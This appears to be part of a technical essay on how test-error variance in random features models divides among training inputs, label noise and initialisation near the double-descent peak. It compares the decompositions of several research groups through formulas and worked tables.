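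Statisticians have long used this decomposition, which they call functional analysis of variance. Lin and Dobriban independently applied it to the same problem. They posted their paper first, although Adlam and Pennington had submitted theirs for publication earlier.

### The terms that diverge

Adlam and Pennington calculated all seven terms for essentially the same model as d'Ascoli and colleagues, again letting n, p and d grow in proportion. They scale the target function to have variance 1. Their main results are:

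- V_L and V_LI are zero.
- Without a ridge penalty, V_SI and V_SLI diverge at p = n, in proportion to 1/|p/n − 1|.
- V_S, V_I, V_SL and the bias stay finite there.
- Without a ridge penalty, the bias never rises as p grows.

The third result has one exception in the proof, when the activation function is linear and n = d. Plain linear regression has its own threshold at that point, and V_SL can diverge.

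The general formulas depend on the solution of two polynomial equations, but they simplify a great deal in the ridgeless limit. Let u be the fraction of the target that the average model recovers, so that its prediction is u times the true value and the bias is (1 − u)². Then

u = [c + ω − √((c + ω)² − 4c²ω)] / (2cω),

where ω is d divided by the smaller of n and p, and c is the ratio ζ/η, which equals 1 for a linear activation function and is smaller for a nonlinear one. Since ω stops changing once p exceeds n, so does the bias. Above the threshold, the terms that involve the first layer are

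V_I + V_SI = (1 − u)/(p/n − 1),

V_SLI = σ²/(p/n − 1).

The two expressions have the same form. Near the threshold, the model amplifies the label noise, which has variance σ², and it amplifies the part of the target it cannot represent as if that part were extra label noise of variance 1 − u. V_I stays finite, so V_SI accounts for all of the divergence in the first expression.

For n = d and the tanh activation function, where c is about 0.93, the theorem gives these values:

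| p/n | Bias | V_S | V_I | V_SI | V_SL | V_SLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.075 | 0.247 | 0.484 | 0.24σ² | 0.76σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.204 | 2.49 | 1.04σ² | 7.96σ² |
| 1.1 | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.147 | 2.24 | 1.38σ² | 10σ² |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.185 | 1.38σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 1.38σ² | 0.11σ² |

With clean labels and p = 1.1n, the interaction V_SI makes up 91 per cent of the variance.

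Label noise is thus unnecessary for the peak, but it makes the peak higher. Adlam and Pennington write that label noise "exacerbates but does not cause double descent". This is correct, but it can make the effect of the noise seem too small. They plot a setting with 16 training examples per input dimension, a tanh activation function and label noise with only a hundredth of the variance of the signal. In that setting, 1 − u is about 0.005, so V_SLI is about twice as large as V_I + V_SI, and label noise supplies about two thirds of the height of the peak.

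Linear random features can also produce a peak with clean labels. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) show that their ridgeless error is (1 − n/d)/(1 − n/p) when labels are clean and n is smaller than both d and p. This error diverges at p = n. With half as many examples as input dimensions and p = 1.1n, it is 5.5 times the variance of the signal. The model amplifies the part of the target in directions that the training inputs miss. Clean labels and a linear activation function therefore remove the peak only when there are at least as many training examples as input dimensions.

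How the variance divides between label noise and training inputs also depends on the target. Adlam and Pennington show that if the target is a wide nonlinear network, its nonlinear part has, in the limit, the same effect on test error as label noise. But this part is a fixed function of the inputs, so its values change only when the inputs are redrawn. The variance that would count as V_SLI if this part were random noise therefore counts as V_SI.

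### Why the inputs and the first layer act together

The peak arises because the matrix of hidden activations is nearly singular at p = n. Each entry, φ(θ·x/√d), combines one first-layer weight vector θ with one training input x. Whether the matrix is nearly singular, and in which direction, depends on all the inputs and all the weight vectors together.

The smallest case has one training example and one hidden unit with a linear activation function, so n = p = 1. If the label is y, the model must choose its output weight so that it predicts y at x. Its prediction at a test input x′ is then

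ŷ(x′) = y(θ·x′)/(θ·x).

This is very large when θ is almost perpendicular to x. If both have length 1 and the angle between them is 89 degrees, then θ·x is about 0.017. At a test input of the same length, 45 degrees from θ, the prediction is about 40 times the label. Neither vector is unusual, since each would give a moderate prediction with most choices of the other. If θ is equally likely to point in any direction, every x of a given length has the same chance of being nearly perpendicular to it. Knowing only x or only θ is therefore not enough to tell whether the prediction will be very large.

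The same is true of large models. Let n = p = 2d, with a nonlinear activation function. The training inputs form a matrix with twice as many rows as columns, and so do the first-layer weights. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the smallest eigenvalue of each is about 0.086 on the scale of the earlier regression table, well above zero. But the activation matrix they jointly produce is square and has singular values close to zero. Some combination of hidden units is therefore close to zero on every training example, and the huge output weight it receives causes the peak.

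Redrawing either the first layer or the inputs, while holding the other fixed, changes which combination is almost silent, so the large errors point in a different direction each time and cancel in the average. The noise from the activation function behaves the same way. In the approximation used by both d'Ascoli and colleagues and Adlam and Pennington, each pairing of a hidden unit with an input has its own random number w, and redrawing either the unit or the input changes w. This "deterministic noise" is therefore an interaction by construction, even though its divergence appears under initialisation in the sequential decomposition.

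Atanasov and colleagues derive the averaged predictors for linear random features with inputs that may be correlated. Averaging over first layers with the training set fixed gives ordinary ridge regression on the original inputs, with a rescaled penalty. Computing this predictor no longer requires inverting a matrix formed from the p hidden units, so the threshold at p = n disappears. Averaging over training sets with the first layer fixed gives the predictor that the model would learn from unlimited data, with an additional ridge penalty if p > n. The error of this predictor has no peak at p = n either.

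As in plain regression, the effect of label noise averages out over the training inputs when n is large, so V_L is zero. Fixing the first layer does not change this, so V_LI is zero as well. Atanasov and colleagues find that both terms are also zero when the inputs are correlated.

The interaction does not dominate in every lazy model. Adlam and Pennington also studied a two-layer network in the lazy regime with both layers trained. A network of width h has h(d + 1) parameters, so it can fit the training set at widths far below n. They nevertheless found a second rise in the variance at a width slightly below n. No term diverges there, and V_I rises along with V_SI and V_SLI. Averaging over many training sets would leave only V_I and make the rise easier to see.

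### The same totals under different names

Adlam and Pennington translate earlier decompositions into their own terms:

| Earlier term | Equivalent in the symmetric decomposition |
|---|---|
| Noise variance (d'Ascoli and colleagues) | V_SL + V_SLI, plus V_L and V_LI, which are zero |
| Initialisation variance (d'Ascoli and colleagues) | V_I + V_SI |
| Sampling variance (d'Ascoli and colleagues) | V_S |
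| Bias (Mei and Montanari) | Bias + V_S + V_I + V_SI |
| Variance (Mei and Montanari) | V_SL + V_SLI |

The two sides therefore agree on the bias, the total variance and the size of every term in the sequential decomposition. They also agree that two separate quantities diverge, one proportional to the signal and the other to the label noise, but they disagree about what to call these quantities.

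The calculations overlap even more than the table suggests. In d'Ascoli and colleagues' formula for averaging K models, V_shared is V_SL, and the part of the noise variance that shrinks as 1/K is V_SLI. The seven terms require only one average product that their paper lacks, M_I, which is for two models with the same first layer and different training sets. We need M_I to separate V_I from V_SI and so determine whether the initialisation variance comes mainly from initialisation alone. It does not at p = 1.1n in the example above, where V_I is 0.147 and V_SI is 2.24.

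Adlam and Pennington object that the noise variance and the initialisation variance do not behave as their names suggest. Averaging over first layers removes the divergence in the noise variance, although the label noise stays the same, and averaging over training sets removes the divergence in the initialisation variance, although the first layer stays the same. They also argue against Mei and Montanari's definition of bias, saying that bias should measure a model's mistaken assumptions, which should not get worse as the model becomes more flexible.

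### Averaging over first layers and training sets

The symmetric decomposition also predicts how much each kind of averaging will help. Draw k_I first layers and k_D training sets, train a model on every combination, and average all k_I × k_D predictions. Adlam and Pennington show that the bias stays the same and that the variance terms become

V_I/k_I,

V_S/k_D, V_L/k_D, V_SL/k_D,

V_SI/(k_I k_D), V_LI/(k_I k_D), V_SLI/(k_I k_D).

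A main effect of the first layer is the error that a given first layer produces on average across training sets. All models with that first layer share this error, so averaging models reduces it only if they have different first layers. An interaction is specific to one combination of first layer and training set and is uncorrelated between combinations, so each additional model helps to average it away, whether the first layer, the training set or both are new.

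The following values are for p = 1.1n in the earlier example, with label noise of variance 0.1.

| First layers k_I | Training sets k_D | V_I | V_S + V_SL | V_SI + V_SLI | Test error including bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.13 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.27 |
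| 1 | ∞ | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Averaging over ten first layers reduces the interactions by exactly as much as averaging over ten training sets. The benefit of ensembling is therefore no better evidence that initialisation causes the variance than the benefit of bagging is that the training set does. Adlam and Pennington checked the formulas against simulations with 8,192 input dimensions, 16,384 training examples and label noise with a fifth of the signal's variance. The peak shrank as they averaged over more first layers or more training sets, as the theory predicted.

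Bagging here means drawing a complete, independent training set of n examples for each k_D. Bagging usually means resampling one training set, which produces overlapping sets that the formula does not cover. The procedure here also differs from that of d'Ascoli and colleagues, who split a single training set among the models.

For a fixed number of models K = k_I k_D, the interactions contribute the same amount however one divides K. The best division depends only on the remaining terms, V_I/k_I and (V_S + V_L + V_SL)/k_D, and their sum is smallest when

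k_D/k_I = (V_S + V_L + V_SL)/V_I.

In the example with label noise of variance 0.1, this ratio is 0.4 at p = 0.5n, 1.5 at p = 1.1n, 4 at p = 2n and 27 at p = 10n. Narrow models benefit more from extra first layers, and wide models from extra training sets. This is because V_I tends to zero as the model widens, while V_S and V_SL stay constant above the threshold.

The rule assumes that every new model requires the same resources. But a new first layer needs only computing time, while a new training set also needs n new labelled examples. Someone with that much extra data would usually train on all of it at once. The rule also leaves out the option of training one larger network. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) reports that in earlier experiments with deep feature-learning networks, ensembling improved performance only slightly compared with increasing network size. That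 fits poorly with the CIFAR-10 result of Geiger and colleagues, in which twenty small networks outperformed a much larger one.

### A defence of the sequential decomposition

The sequential decomposition of d'Ascoli and colleagues is mathematically correct, and each of its terms has a definite meaning. Their noise variance is the amount by which test error would fall if all the training labels were clean. The name is accurate in this sense, although averaging over first layers can remove part of the same variance. Their initialisation variance is the amount that an infinitely large ensemble of models, all trained on the same clean training set, would then remove. Lin and Dobriban interpret V_I + V_SI the same way in the noiseless case. With noisy labels, the ensemble would also remove V_SLI.

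Most people who train a network have one training set but can choose as many initialisations as they like. The variance they could remove by ensembling therefore matters more to them than the variance initialisation would explain if they could average over every possible training set.

But the decomposition cannot be used to rank the sources, because the initialisation variance includes the interaction with the training inputs, V_SI, while the sampling variance leaves it out. With clean labels and p = 1.1n in the tanh example, d'Ascoli and colleagues' definitions give 2.39 for initialisation and 0.08 for the training inputs, a ratio of about 30. The figures become 2.39 and 2.32 if both sources include the interaction, and 0.15 and 0.08 if neither does. Initialisation is slightly ahead either way, but almost all of the thirtyfold gap comes from counting V_SI only towards initialisation.

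## The case for crediting the variance to the training set

One can also credit the interaction between training inputs and initialisation entirely to the training inputs, by treating the random first layer as part of the model, like the number of hidden units. Variance then includes only the changes in prediction caused by a new training set. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, argue that this follows the standard meaning of bias and variance. Mei and Montanari, and Hastie and colleagues, hold the training inputs fixed as well as the first layer, so only label noise produces variance.

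### Variance from label noise alone

E_L denotes the average over label noise, with the training inputs and the first layer held fixed. Mei and Montanari define the variance as the mean squared distance between the prediction ŷ and E_L[ŷ], and the bias as the mean squared distance between E_L[ŷ] and the true function f. E_L[ŷ] is also the prediction of a model trained on clean labels, so their bias is that model's test error.

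That clean-label prediction still depends on the training inputs S and the first layer I. Averaging over both splits the bias in two:

E_{S,I}[(E_L[ŷ] − f)²] = (E[ŷ] − f)² + Var_{S,I}(E_L[ŷ]).

The first term on the right is B, the bias that remains after averaging over all three sources. The second is the variance that S and I explain, V_S + V_I + V_SI. Since V_SI diverges at p = n in the ridgeless limit, the bias on the left diverges too. Mei and Montanari stress the noiseless case because many machine learning tasks are nearly noiseless. They simulated it with three times as many examples as input dimensions.

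Under the same convention, Hastie and colleagues find that the bias of plain regression stays finite, at r²(1 − 1/γ). The bias follows the same formula in their theorem for random features with an activation function that has no linear part. It stays finite there because the labels are a linear function of the hidden activations plus noise, so the model can represent the target exactly and amplifies only the noise. Mei and Montanari's target is instead a function of the inputs, and a finite set of nonlinear random features cannot represent it exactly.

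One can reasonably argue for holding the inputs and the first layer fixed, because anyone who trains the model can see them, while the noise in the labels is hidden. This convention also lets one calculate the variance without knowing the target function. Adlam and Pennington reject it, but they acknowledge its "nice property" that the variance vanishes when the labels are clean.

The convention does not distort the total error either. Mei and Montanari prove that when n, p and d are large, the test error is almost the same for every draw of inputs, noise and first layer, so the peak does not come from a few unlucky draws. But models with equal errors can make very different predictions. If two models are wrong by the same amount in different directions, their average is more accurate than either. Mei and Montanari include this scatter between models in the bias, though most people would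 call it variance.

### Holding only the first layer fixed

Rocks and Mehta, physicists at Boston University, redraw the inputs and the labels together. For a given first layer, they average the predictions over training sets. The bias is the squared difference between that average and the true function, and the variance is the scatter of individual predictions around it. Only then do they average both quantities over first layers. Because they take this last average after squaring, differences between first layers add to the bias and never to the variance. In the symmetric terms,

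bias = B + V_I,

variance = V_S + V_L + V_SL + V_SI + V_LI + V_SLI.

They measure the bias directly in simulations. They draw one first layer and two independent training sets, train a model on each set, and multiply the two models' errors at the same test points. Over many repetitions, the part of each error that is specific to its training set cancels, and the average product is the bias. They then subtract the bias and any test noise from the test error to get the variance. They use 512 training examples and a signal with ten times the variance of the noise, and repeat each simulation 1,000 times, or 150,000 times for simulations exactly at a threshold.

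The exact formulas come from the cavity method of statistical physics, which compares the fitted model with a slightly larger one that has one more training example, input dimension and parameter. In a large system these additions barely change the solution, and this gives a closed set of equations for the average errors. Like the replica method, the calculation assumes a symmetric form for the solution, and the simulations support that assumption.

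Take a linear target of variance 1 and an activation function whose average is zero, and write u again for the fraction of the target that the average model recovers and c for ζ/η. The bias then simplifies to

bias = [(1 − u)² + (1/c − 1)(d/p)u²] / [1 − (d/p)u²].

For the tanh example with n = d and p = 1.1n, this gives 0.204, the sum of Adlam and Pennington's values for B (0.057) and V_I (0.147). Two groups using different methods got the same number and disagree only about what to call it.

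The variance diverges at p = n, but the bias stays finite. Beyond the threshold, u stops changing while d/p continues to fall, so the bias declines towards (1 − u)². Rocks and Mehta therefore find the textbook trade-off, in which bias falls as variance rises, only below the threshold, since both fall above it.

They too trace the divergence to directions that the training set covers poorly. They measure coverage along the direction with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, as the ratio of the training examples' spread to the test examples' spread. In plain regression with 200 examples, this ratio was about 0.7 below the threshold, 0.006 at the threshold and 1.9 beyond it. The errors caused by poor coverage count as variance because they cancel when averaged over training sets.

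### A peak without label noise or initialisation

The training set can contribute variance separately from label noise, because the part of the variance that is proportional to the signal can diverge by itself. Rocks and Mehta describe this as a biased model mistaking signal for noise.

One of their examples is plain regression on a target that is the tanh of a linear function. The nonlinear part of this target has only about 7 per cent of the variance of the linear part, but the regression cannot represent it, so it acts like label noise. With clean labels and p = 1.1n, the nonlinear part adds variance equal to 0.0747/0.1, or about 0.75, times the variance of the linear part. At p = n, the added variance diverges.

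This model has a peak even though it has no label noise and no random initialisation, the two sources to which d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the peak. It shows that a peak does not, in general, require either source. This does not contradict their calculation, which was for random features, where an initialisation is always present. However, every model with an interpolation threshold has a finite training set.

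### When a nearly singular first layer does no harm

*Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (Rocks and Mehta, 2022) provides more evidence. It uses a linear activation function, so the activation matrix is the product of the n × d matrix of training inputs and the d × p matrix of first-layer weights. Either matrix can be nearly singular, and their product can be nearly singular even when neither matrix is. These three cases occur at different model sizes.

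| Boundary | What produces the small eigenvalues | Variance, ridgeless, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| n = d, with p larger | training inputs | diverges |
| p = d, with n larger | first layer | stays finite |
| p = n, with d larger | product of the two | diverges |

The bias stays finite in all three cases. At p = d, the first layer is a square matrix with singular values close to zero, so some combination of hidden units barely varies across the training examples, and the model may give it a very large output weight. This weight adds little test error, because test inputs pass through the same first layer and the combination barely varies across them either. When the training inputs themselves cover a direction poorly, a large weight along it can cause large test errors, because the test inputs still vary in that direction.

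Training and test examples are drawn separately, but both pass through the same first layer. This is the best physical reason for treating the first layer differently from the training set. It also explains why an unlucky first layer cannot cause a divergence on its own, which agrees with Adlam and Pennington's finding that V_I is finite.

Near n = d, when d is slightly smaller than n, all of the variance comes from the training set under any convention for dividing it. The network has enough hidden units to represent every linear function, so it makes the same predictions as plain regression whatever its first layer.

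However, the disputed peak is the one at p = n, where the small eigenvalues are those of the product. The argument about shared first layers shows that this peak requires the training sample, but the effect is joint, and the argument gives no reason to attribute all of it to the sample.

### Does the first layer belong to the model?

A practitioner typically chooses an architecture, draws one set of starting weights and trains on one sample. In a random features model, the first layer is then a known matrix that the practitioner can save and reuse. The practitioner still does not know how much the fitted function depends on the particular sample drawn, which is what statisticians have traditionally used variance to measure. On this view, a random first layer restricts what the model can learn, much as leaving out some of the input variables would.

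The linear model makes this argument precise. A network with p < d linear hidden units depends on its inputs only along p random directions. On average, it cannot fit a fraction 1 − p/d of a linear target, even with unlimited data. Below the interpolation threshold, Rocks and Mehta's bias is exactly 1 − p/d. Averaging over first layers too reduces the bias to (1 − p/d)², which is less than the error that would remain in a typical single network with unlimited data.

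Rocks and Mehta therefore object that averaging over first layers measures the bias of an ensemble, "rather than the actual model under consideration". The objection applies equally to d'Ascoli and colleagues, Adlam and Pennington, and Lin and Dobriban, who disagree about the source of the variance. Rocks and Mehta also find it paradoxical that the ensemble's bias stops falling at the threshold, as though extra hidden units no longer helped a network express complex relationships.

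The next table compares the conventions for linear random features with d = 2n, clean labels and a target of variance 1. Above the threshold, Rocks and Mehta's bias is (1 − n/d)²/(1 − n²/(pd)). With clean labels, Mei and Montanari's bias is the whole test error.

| p/n | Bias, averaging over label noise only | Bias, averaging over training sets | Bias, averaging over training sets and first layers |
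|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

At p = 1.1n, Rocks and Mehta's variance is 5.5 − 0.46 = 5.04. Two models with the same first layer and different training sets would therefore differ by about 10 in mean square, twice the variance, and so would two models with the same training set and different first layers. The argument from practice thus depends on what the practitioner will change. The effect of the training set matters a great deal to someone who retrains a saved network on fresh data, but someone with a single dataset can change only the first layer.

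The appeal to tradition is also weaker than it looks. Rocks and Mehta take their definition from Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which averages over training sets. In a model with no random initialisation, averaging over training sets is the same as averaging over everything, so we cannot infer from the classical definition which of the two to carry over to random features. Adlam and Pennington also point out that traditional definitions differ on whether to redraw the inputs.

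Rocks and Mehta object more specifically that holding the training inputs fixed creates a mismatch with the test inputs, which still come from the full distribution, and that the resulting error is counted as bias. This fairly describes why Mei and Montanari's bias is so large near the threshold.

### The objections from width and from ensembling

Adlam and Pennington argue that bias should not get worse as a model becomes more flexible. Averaging over label noise alone violates this, since the resulting bias in the table rises from 1.5 to 5.5 before falling to 0.56. Mei and Montanari's bias measures something different and useful, the error that would remain with clean labels, but "bias" is a misleading name for it because most of it disappears when one averages several models. Rocks and Mehta's bias meets Adlam and Pennington's requirement, since it falls at every step in the table.

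Their convention has more trouble with ensembling. With p = 1.1n again, averaging models over infinitely many first layers on a single training set reduces the bias from 0.46 to 0.25 and the variance from 5.04 to 0.25. One could not predict this from the original two numbers, because they don't separate out the part of the variance that depends on the first layer. The fall in bias also breaks the usual rule that averaging models leaves the bias unchanged.

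Rocks and Mehta can answer that an ensemble is a different model with its own bias and variance. This is a good answer for random features, because an infinite ensemble above the threshold makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and their formulas already give that network's bias and variance as 0.25 each. In practice, however, one has to repeat the calculation for every ensemble size, while the symmetric terms give all the sizes at once. Their decomposition does predict the effect of averaging over training sets while keeping the same first layer. Averaging over ten independent training sets would divide the variance by ten and leave the bias unchanged, reducing the test error from 5.5 to about 0.96.

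A more serious difficulty is that the attribution follows from the definition. Once the first layer is fixed, only the training set can vary, so all the variance must come from it. The divergence of Rocks and Mehta's variance is therefore not evidence that the first layer is unimportant, and they do not claim it is. They conclude that overparameterised models depend on "a subtle interplay between model architecture and random sampling". Since they count the first layer as architecture, this is close to what Adlam and Pennington mean by an interaction.

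### Where the facts are in dispute

Whether the first layer counts as part of the model or part of the noise depends on the definition used. The groups agree on the test error of these models, and their formulas can be translated into one another. Lin and Dobriban describe Rocks and Mehta's result as similar to their own, in that the error diverges at the threshold because the variance is large.

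Some claims about the training inputs are factual, though. A single network can give unstable predictions when retrained on fresh inputs with clean labels, even though the sampling variance that d'Ascoli and colleagues report is finite. In the example above, the mean squared difference between two such runs is about ten times the variance of the target.

Whether any of this carries over to networks that learn their features is also a factual question. Rocks and Mehta point out that their models train in the lazy regime and have a single best solution. Fixing the first layer of a random features model fixes its features, but fixing the starting weights of a network that trains every layer does not, because its final features also depend on the training set. This makes it harder to regard the initialisation as a fixed restriction on what the model can express.

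## How the order of attribution changes the answer

Lin and Dobriban studied a network simple enough that every term of the symmetric decomposition has a closed formula, which makes it possible to compare all six orders of averaging exactly. They proved the formulas using results on random orthogonal matrices from wireless communications research.

### A linear network with an orthogonal first layer

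The network has two layers and no activation function. Its inputs have d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one. For an input x it computes

ŷ(x) = a · (Wx),

where W is the random first layer, a fixed p × d matrix, and a is the vector of p output weights. Training chooses a by minimising half the average squared training error plus λ/2 times the squared length of a. The labels are a linear function of the input, which we can scale to have variance 1, plus noise of variance σ².

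D'Ascoli and colleagues, like Adlam and Pennington, draw the entries of W independently from a Gaussian distribution. Lin and Dobriban instead draw W at random from all matrices whose rows are perpendicular and have length one. Such a matrix projects the input onto p random directions without stretching or shrinking it along any of them.

This choice keeps the formulas short but limits the model. There cannot be more than d perpendicular directions, so p cannot exceed d, and the network can be overparameterised (p > n) only if the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. At p = d the first layer only rotates the input, which does not change the predictions of ridge regression, so initialisation contributes no variance. Lin and Dobriban defend the restriction by arguing that a network should not need more high-level features than it has raw inputs, just as an image of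 a face has fewer features such as eyes than it has pixels. They also analyse nonlinear activation functions, but for those they give only the bias and the total variance, without separating the variance into its terms.

### Formulas for the terms

V_L and V_LI are zero, as they are in Adlam and Pennington's model. The other five terms depend on how ridge regression treats each direction of the hidden activations. Let s be an eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix, which measures how far the training examples spread out along one direction. Ridge regression recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the slope in that direction, and label noise adds variance in proportion to s/(s + λ)². Write ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the eigenvalues, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Two quantities then describe a single network:

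u = (p/d)⟨s/(s + λ)⟩,

A = (p/n)⟨s/(s + λ)²⟩.

Here u is the fraction of the target that the average model recovers, so the bias is (1 − u)². Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²A to the variance of the predictions, where A is the amplification factor.

Averaging over first layers gives ridge regression on the original inputs with a larger penalty, as Atanasov and colleagues also found for Gaussian first layers. In Lin and Dobriban's model the larger penalty is

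λ′ = λ + ((d − p)/2p)[λ + 1 − p/n + √((λ + p/n − 1)² + 4λ)].

If t is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the original training inputs, the amplification factor of this infinite ensemble is A′ = (d/n)⟨t/(t + λ′)²⟩. With some rearrangement, the theorem then says:

- V_S = ⟨t²/(t + λ′)²⟩ − u²
- V_I = u²(d/p − 1)
- V_SL = σ²A′
- V_SLI = σ²(A − A′)
- V_S + V_I + V_SI = (1 − p/d)A + (p/d)⟨s²/(s + λ)²⟩ − u²

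V_SI follows from the last line by subtraction. (One line of the published definition of V_SLI leaves out V_SL, which is a misprint.)

The first part of the last line shows the source of the interaction between inputs and initialisation. As with Gaussian first layers, the network misses a fraction 1 − p/d of the target and amplifies that fraction as it does label noise.

### One network at the threshold

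Lin and Dobriban illustrate their theorem with p/d = 0.8, label noise of standard deviation σ = 0.3 and a small ridge penalty, λ = 0.01. The variance peaks close to d/n = 1.25, where p = n. A network with n = 1,000 training examples, d = 1,250 input dimensions and p = 1,000 hidden units has these ratios.

At this point u = 0.724, A = 4.52, λ′ = 0.036 and A′ = 1.90. The theorem gives the following rounded values.

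| Term | Value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| V_S (training inputs alone) | 0.145 | 9.8% |
| V_I (initialisation alone) | 0.131 | 8.9% |
| V_SI | 0.792 | 53.7% |
| V_SL | 0.171 | 11.6% |
| V_SLI | 0.236 | 16.0% |
| Total | 1.474 | 100% |

Adding the bias of only 0.076 brings the test error to 1.55, almost all of it from variance. A network that predicted zero for every input would do better, with an error of 1.

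Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why V_SI and V_SLI are so large at the threshold. The amplification factor of 4.52 explains much of it. The 1,000 hidden units miss a fifth of the target, and the missed part acts as noise of variance 0.2, more than twice the label noise variance of 0.09. After amplification, the missed part contributes 0.90 and the label noise 0.41. An infinite ensemble, which has no threshold at p = n, amplifies label noise by a factor of only 1.90.

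The formulas are exact only for infinitely large networks, but Lin and Dobriban found close agreement in simulations with 150 training examples. They checked the test error by training networks. They estimated that computing the separate terms from their definitions could take about 50,000 simulated samples, so they instead evaluated the matrix expressions from their proof on every pairing of 20 or 50 sets of inputs with as many first layers. This is a good test of the large-network limit, but it assumes that the algebra before that step is correct.

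### Six ways to divide the same variance

Averaging over a source removes every term that has its letter in the subscript. To find the share of each source in a sequential decomposition, one therefore goes through the sources in order and gives each one all the remaining terms that contain it. For any order (a, b, c), where a is the source to average over first,

share of a = V_a + V_ab + V_ac + V_abc,

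share of b = V_b + V_bc,

share of c = V_c.

For the network above, the six orders give these shares, rounded to whole percentages.

| Order of averaging | Training inputs (S) | Label noise (L) | Initialisation (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, I, S | 10% | 28% | 63% |
| L, S, I | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| S, L, I | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| S, I, L | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| I, L, S | 10% | 12% | 79% |
| I, S, L | 21% | 0% | 79% |
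| Average of the six | 48% | 11% | 41% |

In the order L, I, S, label noise and initialisation together account for 90 per cent of the variance, so the conclusion of d'Ascoli and colleagues holds for this network too. Swapping I and S reduces the combined share of label noise and initialisation to 36 per cent and raises the share of the training inputs from 10 to 64 per cent. Averaging over the inputs first leaves only 9 per cent for label noise and initialisation.

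Lin and Dobriban plotted three of the six orders of label noise (L), training inputs (S) and initialisation (I): L, S, I; L, I, S; and S, L, I. They traced the disagreement between the first two to V_SI, the interaction between S and I. This term makes up more than half of the variance and is attributed to whichever of S and I comes first. The training inputs therefore account for less than half of the variance in the three orders that put I before S, and more than half in the other three.

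The order also determines which sources appear to cause the peak. Lin and Dobriban prove that only V_SI and V_SLI diverge in the ridgeless limit, as in Adlam and Pennington's model. In the order L, I, S, the shares of label noise and initialisation therefore diverge, as d'Ascoli and colleagues reported. In the order L, S, I, the shares of label noise and the training inputs diverge. In the other four orders, only the share of the first source averaged over diverges, and the share of label noise remains finite or is zero.

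### The question each order answers

The shares in each order are successive falls in test error. One starts with a single network, averages over one source after another, and records how much the error drops at each step. For the same network:

| Order of averaging | Single network | After one source | After two | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, I, S | 1.55 | 1.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| L, S, I | 1.55 | 1.14 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
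| S, L, I | 1.55 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| S, I, L | 1.55 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| I, L, S | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| I, S, L | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Since averaging over label noise amounts to cleaning the labels, and averaging over initialisation to using an infinite ensemble, each row answers a practical or at least an imaginable question:

- **L, I, S:** How much would clean labels help, and how much would an infinite ensemble help after that?
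- **L, S, I:** How much would clean labels help, and how much of the remaining error would disappear if one kept the same first layer and averaged over many sets of training inputs?
- **S, L, I:** How much do the predictions depend on the training inputs if the noise values and the first layer stay the same, and how much would clean labels help after averaging over those inputs?
- **S, I, L:** After averaging over the training inputs, how much would an infinite ensemble help, and does any effect of label noise remain?
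- **I, L, S:** How much would an infinite ensemble help, and how much would clean labels help someone who already has one?
- **I, S, L:** How much would an infinite ensemble help, and how much would its predictions still depend on the training inputs if the noise values stayed the same?

Clean labels show why the answers differ. They reduce the error by 0.41 for a single network but by only 0.17 for an infinite ensemble, because the ensemble already averages away much of the error that noisy labels cause. Someone deciding whether to pay for better labels should use the figure for the model they intend to deploy.

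The two orders that begin with S describe an experiment possible only in simulation, because new real-world examples bring new label noise. For this network, however, V_L and V_LI are zero, so averaging over complete training sets removes the same 91 per cent of the variance as averaging over inputs alone.

Some researchers choose what to average over to suit their question. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* holds the training set fixed and averages only over random features, because it studies the variance that comes from using finitely many of them. In the symmetric terms, this variance is initialisation's share when I comes first.

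*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) avoids choosing an order by defining two variances: one over datasets with the initialisation fixed, and one over initialisations with the dataset fixed. For Lin and Dobriban's network, these would be 91 and 79 per cent of the total. They add up to 170 per cent because both include V_SI and V_SLI, which is a problem only if readers treat them as shares of one whole.

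### Measuring a source with pairs of runs

One can also measure the largest and smallest share of the variance due to each source without attributing the variance in any particular order. The methods come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty about a computer model's inputs affects its output.

A source's share is largest when it comes first in the order of attribution. That share, which sensitivity analysts call the source's total effect, is half the mean squared difference between the predictions of two trained networks that differ only in that source. In the example, the mean squared difference is 2.69 if only the training inputs change, 2.32 if only the first layer changes and 0.81 if only the label noise changes.

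A source has its smallest share of the variance when it comes last in the order of attribution. This share, called the main effect, is the covariance between the predictions of two networks that have only that source in common. It is 0.145 for the training inputs, 0.131 for initialisation and zero for label noise.

Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, explains main and total effects in terms of control. The main effect of a source is how much variance you control by controlling that source. The total effect is the most damage an adversary could do by controlling it. An adversary who chose this network's first layer after seeing the training set could do a lot of damage, because almost any training set has some first layers that suit it badly. Someone who chose the first layer without knowing the training set would have much less influence over the result.

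### What holds in every order

The total variance and the bias are the same in all six orders, and so is the conclusion that no source explains much of the variance alone. The source that comes last never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance, and the interactions together account for 81 per cent.

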